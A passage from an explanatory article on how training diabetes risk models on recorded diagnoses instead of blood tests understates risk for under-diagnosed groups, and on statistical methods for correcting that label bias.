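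Later diagnoses have two weaknesses even for diabetes. First, many of the people diagnosed later became ill after enrolment. Fewer than a quarter of those diagnosed within five years had a high HbA1c at the start, so an auditor who used later diagnoses to check calibration would be measuring future risk as well as existing disease. Second, doctors may have been slower to diagnose non-white participants. Within five years, they had recorded 75% of the missed cases among non-white participants and 82% among white participants. That difference could be chance, and it shrank once the researchers allowed for non-white participants' slightly milder diabetes.

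### How far the result reaches

UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, and only 5.5% of the people invited took part (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017, *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*). Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) compared participants with census data on the invited population in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*. Participants were about half as likely to report poor health (4.4% against 9.3%) and more likely to be white (94.6% against 88.8%). In the national survey, 30% of people with type 2 diabetes were undiagnosed, well above the rate in this cohort, so a model trained on ordinary patients' records might miss more cases.

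Each participant had a single HbA1c reading, and there is little evidence on whether high readings lasted. UK Biobank measured 44 people with undiagnosed diabetes again a few years later. By then 21 had a recorded diagnosis, and of the other 23, 10 were still in the diabetes range and 13 were not. But raising the cut-off to 7.0%, which excludes most borderline readings, increased the shortfall from training on records to 32%. UK Biobank's HbA1c results also run lower than those from general practice. When Jeong and colleagues corrected for this, the number of undiagnosed cases rose from 1,245 to 1,890. Retraining then raised the share found among non-white participants from 36% to 84%, much as it had without the correction.

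The result for non-white participants is based on 157 people with undiagnosed diabetes, enough to establish a large increase but not to analyze each ethnic group separately. Risk varied widely among those groups. Anderson and colleagues found undiagnosed diabetes in 3.6% of South Asian, 3.0% of Black and 1.1% of Chinese participants. If the retrained model also flagged three-quarters of Chinese participants for testing, it did so for a group whose risk was much closer to that of white participants. The Chinese sample contained only 15 undiagnosed cases, too few to check the result for that group.

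All the models were trained and tested within this one cohort. The record-trained model did worse than the retrained one in the English and Welsh practices but found slightly more diabetes in Scotland, a difference well within chance. No comparable study seems to exist for the US, where gaps in insurance could make the recording of diagnoses more unequal than under the National Health Service. The 26% shortfall is best treated as evidence that the choice of label can matter a good deal when tests are scarce, not as an estimate for American clinics.

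## Correcting the label when blood tests are few or missing

Most developers lack blood test data as extensive as UK Biobank's. Some can afford to test a few thousand patients. Others have a public survey, the results of tests that doctors happened to order, or only the diagnoses. Methods exist for each case, but they all replace the missing blood tests with an assumption about how diabetes cases get recorded. The results depend more on that assumption when there are fewer tests.

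### Blood tests for a random sample of patients

A developer who can test a random sample of patients can use the results in two ways. One is to train a new model only on the tested patients who have no diagnosis. The other is to keep the model trained on everyone's diagnoses and use the tests only to estimate the recording rate c(x) for people with different characteristics. They then convert each score into the chance of undiagnosed diabetes, using the formula for u(x) given earlier. The second method seems to make better use of the data because it also draws on the records of untested patients.

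Jeong and colleagues compared the two approaches in UK Biobank. They first tested the correction under the best conditions, estimating c(x) from the blood tests of everyone in the training data. The models used 115 inputs, which excluded the history of medical codes. The table gives the number of cases found per 1,000 tests when a clinic tests the highest-scoring 10% of people without a record.

| Score | Logistic regression | Boosting |
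|---|---|---|
| Trained on diagnoses, uncorrected | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| Rescaled to the risk of total diabetes | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Rescaled to the risk of undiagnosed diabetes | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| Trained directly on blood tests | 20.5 | 19.4 |

With logistic regression, rescaling the scores to estimate undiagnosed diabetes recovered about half of what training on diagnoses had lost, but with boosting it gained almost nothing. Dividing each score by the recording rate to estimate total diabetes made little difference with either method.

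The correction probably falls short because it combines the errors of two models, and small errors in c(x) have a large effect where doctors have diagnosed nearly everyone.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with blood tests from a random 10% of the training data, about 14,000 people, of whom only about 100 had undiagnosed diabetes. Direct training found 16.8 cases per 1,000 tests and the correction found 16.4, a difference well within chance. The results for kidney disease were also too close to separate the two methods, and for anaemia direct training found more cases (66.1 against 61.6). A developer with a random sample therefore has little reason to choose the correction, which is more complicated.

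Neither method clearly beat the uncorrected model, though. The uncorrected model found 15.6 cases per 1,000 tests, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the 14,000 tests may not have improved results for diabetes. A hundred cases is not many for a model with 115 inputs, and a simpler model based on age, BMI and a few other facts would probably make better use of them. Another use for a small sample, suggested by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, is to check which inputs improve predictions of the true outcome.

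The study gives no results by ethnicity for rescaling, so it is unclear whether rescaling would find the non-white participants that retraining found. Both methods also require a sample that is close to random, so HbA1c results from routine care are no substitute, and refusals can bias either method.

### A survey that tested everyone

A developer who cannot test anyone can use a survey's blood tests to recalibrate the model, which means keeping the model and changing how its scores translate into risk. The developer runs the model on the survey's participants and fits a separate curve for each group, turning a score *s* into a measured risk *p*:

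ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))

The number *a* raises or lowers all of a group's scores, and *b* stretches or compresses them. If the survey lacks the model's inputs, the developer can only divide each group's scores by that group's published recording rate.

In the invented audit from earlier, doctors had diagnosed 90% of cases in group A and 70% in group B at every level of risk. Dividing each group's scores by its rate recovers everyone's true risk. People in B with a true risk of 6% then score 6% instead of 4.2%, which puts them above the clinic's 5% threshold. The share of undiagnosed cases in B that the clinic sends for a test rises from 40% to 76%, the same as in A.

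The correction fixes every patient's score only because everyone in a group has the same recording rate. Suppose instead that everyone in a group has a true risk of 6%, but doctors have diagnosed 90% of cases in the insured half and 50% in the uninsured half. A model that uses insurance as an input gives the two halves scores of 5.4% and 3.0%. Multiplying both by 1.43 corrects the group's average, but the scores become 7.7% and 4.3%, so the uninsured half still misses out on a test.

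No published study appears to have recalibrated a diabetes model by group against a survey. Jeong and colleagues recalibrated their main models, which used all 627 inputs, but for the whole cohort at once. After that, the diagnosis-trained model predicted 15.5 cases per 1,000 tests among the people it selected, close to the actual 15.2. But recalibration did not make it better at choosing people, so it still did much worse than the model trained on blood tests.

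Recalibrating by group could change who gets a test, and the study's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The diagnosis-trained model did not select about 4,500 non-white participants, 2.4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 1.3% of the white participants it selected. Separate calibration curves for the two groups would therefore have moved most of the non-white participants ahead of most of the white ones. If the clinic had tested every non-white participant and given the remaining tests to the highest-scoring white participants, it would have found roughly 290 cases, compared with 250 using the original model and 340 with full retraining.

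Recalibration also depends on which blood test the developer chooses. Based on the NHANES recording rates for HbA1c, the developer should multiply White adults' scores by 1.15 and Black adults' scores by 1.20. Based on the rates for fasting glucose, the factors are 1.22 and 1.11, so White adults' scores rise more than Black adults' scores. Either way, the clinic has to use each patient's race to calculate the score. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that corrections based on protected group membership may conflict with legal rules against treating people differently.

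### Published recording rates

Mikhaeil and colleagues correct a model without using individual blood tests at all. Their Bayesian measurement model, which combines data with prior knowledge, treats diabetes as something nobody observes directly and describes how it leads to a diagnosis. Each person has a hidden severity *u*, which depends on the inputs and on random variation. The person has diabetes if

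u ≥ 0

and has a diagnosis only if

u ≥ t + e

The threshold *t* is higher for uninsured people than for insured people, because an uninsured person's diabetes has to be more severe before a doctor diagnoses it. The small random amount *e* is never negative and allows for individual differences, such as a reluctance to see doctors.

Because *t* cannot be determined from diagnoses alone, the researchers based it on the earlier estimates that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured people. Starting from a total prevalence of 14%, they calculated how far the threshold had to rise to leave those shares undiagnosed. The rise was 0.38 for uninsured people and 0.21 for insured people, in the same units as the total *z* in logistic regression.

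An insured person and an uninsured person might both have a true risk of 10%. If we leave out *e*, the insured person has an 8.3% chance of a diagnosis and the uninsured person has a 7.1% chance, and an ordinary model would give them those scores. The measurement model reverses the shift and gives both of them 10%.

The hidden severity also means that doctors find a larger share of cases among people at higher risk. At very low risk, the thresholds imply that doctors record about 81% of cases among insured people and 68% among uninsured people. At a risk of 50%, these shares rise to 90% and 81%.

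Mikhaeil and colleagues checked the model against NHANES data from 2011 to 2018. For both insured and uninsured people, its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true outcomes. The log score measures how good predicted probabilities are, with 0 being perfect. The model's log score improved from −0.333 to −0.324, the same as that of the model trained on the true outcomes.

However, the correction was likely to fit in that test because the 29% and 16% came from the same national survey in overlapping years. A clinic whose patients differ from the national average can't count on the same result, but it can at least rerun the model with higher and lower thresholds and see which patients' scores change enough to affect a decision.

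The model corrects for insurance but not race, so it would leave most of the error in Asian adults' scores. They are about as likely as White adults to have insurance, yet they have the lowest recording rates in NHANES. A developer could give each racial group its own threshold, but would need a reliable estimate of each group's recording rate.

### Test results that doctors chose to order

Medical records usually show who was tested and what the result was. In *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) use both facts to estimate risk for tested and untested patients. In their model, a patient's risk depends on the recorded inputs and on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks to the doctor. The chance of being tested depends on that risk and on other factors, such as screening rules or poor access to care.

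The test results alone are consistent with almost any level of disease among the untested. The method therefore also requires that the developer know how common the disease is overall, and that at least one input have no effect on testing among people at the same risk.

Balachandar and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer in 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, about half of whom had a mammogram over the next ten years. Among the untested women who came back for a later visit, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. Without the figure for overall prevalence, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts earlier research.

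National surveys provide the prevalence of diabetes. Finding an input that doesn't influence testing is harder, because screening guidelines base testing directly on age, BMI and family history. Waist circumference might qualify, since the guidelines don't use it.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, do without a prevalence figure. They start with a model trained on tested patients and then alternate between two steps:

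1. Give each untested patient a provisional probability of disease, taken from the current model, instead of counting them as healthy.
2. Refit the model to the test results and the provisional probabilities together. A penalty lowers the predictions for untested patients, most of all for the kinds of patient doctors usually test. It has little effect on the kinds they seldom test, which counteracts undertesting.

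In simulations in which doctors tested a quarter of patients, the method had a median AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy. Training on tested patients alone did slightly better in the typical simulation (0.82) but much worse in the least favourable one (0.62, compared with 0.77 for the method). On real hospital data on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with simulated testing decisions, the method had an AUC of 0.62, close to the 0.63 of a model trained on the true outcomes. AUC measures only ranking, so these results provide little information about calibration.

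Chang and Wiens assume that among patients with the same other inputs, group membership affects who gets tested but not who has the disease. This assumption is badly wrong for a diabetes model based on age and BMI, because diabetes is more than twice as common in Asian adults as in White adults of the same age, sex and BMI.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues build a correction from the signs of late diagnosis described earlier, using the timing of tests and the stage of disease at diagnosis. They use a hidden Markov model, which describes movement between states that are not directly observed. The states here are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period a person may move to the next state, and if they are tested, the test shows which state they are in. The chance of being tested depends on the person's state and characteristics.

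Fitting this model to the records gives separate estimates of how quickly the disease develops and how often each group gets tested. For each undiagnosed person in the less-tested group, the researchers then calculate the chance that they would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as a better-monitored reference group. They use those chances to fill in new outcomes and train an ordinary risk model on the result.

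In a simulation of 50,000 people, doctors tested early cases half as often in the underserved group. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 in that group, and the correction lowered it to 1.02. Removing group membership from the inputs lowered the ratio only to 1.30.

The correction worked less well when the simulation violated the correction's assumptions. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the underserved group, the method overcorrected, giving a ratio of 0.90.

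Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Among people without diabetes, whom doctors test less often for kidney disease, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the "observed" cases included outcomes that the method had filled in. The ratio therefore shows that the new risk model's results match those of the hidden Markov model, but it doesn't show that either model matches measured kidney function.

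Even when its assumptions hold, the method estimates how many people would be diagnosed if everyone were tested at the reference group's rate, not how many have the disease. If doctors have diagnosed 87% of cases in the reference group, the corrected scores will still be about 13% too low.

Applying the method to diabetes would raise further problems. HbA1c at diagnosis could serve as the measure of stage, but HbA1c differs by race at the same glucose level, and the method would count that difference as late diagnosis. The method also does not allow people to move back to an earlier state, though some UK Biobank participants had a high HbA1c that later fell back below the diabetes range.

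### Diagnoses alone

When only diagnoses are available, the simplest correction is to assume that the recording rate, *c*, is the same for everyone. This assumption is standard in learning from positive and unlabeled data, and Jeong and colleagues trace it to a 2008 paper by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto. If it holds, the people with a diagnosis are a random sample of those with diabetes, and dividing every score by *c* gives the true risk.

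Even a constant *c* is hard to estimate from diagnoses, because no combination of age, weight and family history makes diabetes certain. If one did, the share of people with that combination who had a diagnosis would equal *c*.

Knowing the average recording rate also would not fix the differences between groups. Suppose a developer divides every score by 0.85, while the true rates are the NHANES ones for HbA1c. A White patient with a true risk of 10% would get a corrected score of 10.2%, and an Asian patient with the same risk would get 9.2%. The ranking of patients would not change. The assumption of a single recording rate was also far from true in UK Biobank, where rates varied widely between participants.

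If a method lets the rate vary from person to person, we again cannot distinguish low risk from poor recording using diagnoses alone. As Jeong and colleagues point out, such methods must therefore restrict how the rate depends on the inputs, and we cannot check from the records whether the restriction is right.

Removing an input can sometimes improve a model without any estimate of *c*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved when this works. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the label, *Z* the input in question and *X* all the other inputs, and suppose that the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. If

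Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)

have opposite signs, then leaving out *Z* reduces the average squared error in predicting *Y*, provided the model was making some use of *Z*. Each covariance shows whether the two quantities tend to rise together among people who are alike in *X*. Training on the label gives *Z* a weight that pushes predictions towards *Y′*, and when the signs differ, that pushes them away from *Y*.

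Health insurance could meet this condition, though the gain from leaving it out may be small. In the earlier example, 10% of uninsured people and 9% of insured people had diabetes, but the model scored them 7.1% and 7.6%. If the groups are equal in size, a model without insurance gives everyone 7.3%. The typical error (the root of the average squared error) falls only from 2.29 to 2.23 percentage points, because both groups' scores are still far too low. Leaving insurance out also made little difference in real data. In the NHANES comparison by Mikhaeil and colleagues, the diagnosis-trained model had a log score of −0.333 with or without insurance.

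The number of doctor visits is harder to judge. People with diabetes probably see doctors more often than other people of the same age and weight, because they have more health problems. More visits would then be associated with both more diagnoses and more total diabetes, so the theorem would give no reason to drop visits.

For a clinic looking for undiagnosed cases, the true outcome is instead undiagnosed diabetes. Frequent visits may make a diagnosis more likely but undiagnosed diabetes less likely, which could explain why the British models trained on diagnoses did better with fewer inputs. The theorem does not strictly apply to those models because they were not linear. A developer who has only diagnoses also cannot check whether an input is positively or negatively linked to the true outcome.

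### Matching the method to the data

| Data available | Method | Assumption to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Blood tests for a random sample | Train on tested people without a diagnosis | People who accept a test resemble those who refuse |
| Blood tests for a random sample, plus everyone's diagnoses | Estimate c(x) and rescale | The estimated recording rates are accurate for every kind of patient |
| A survey with blood tests and the model's inputs | Recalibrate by group | Recording rates vary little among people in the same group with the same score |
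| Published recording rates | Measurement model | The rates apply to these patients, and the model includes what drives differences in recording |
| Doctors' test results and the overall prevalence | Model testing decisions together with the disease | At least one input affects testing only through risk |
| Doctors' test results alone | Fill in provisional outcomes for untested patients | Group membership does not affect disease once the inputs are fixed |
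| Test dates and stage at diagnosis | Hidden Markov model | The disease progresses at the same speed in every group and never reverses |
| Diagnoses alone | Divide by a constant recording rate | Doctors have diagnosed the same share of cases among all kinds of patient |
| Diagnoses alone | Drop an input | The input is linked to diagnosis and to disease in opposite directions |
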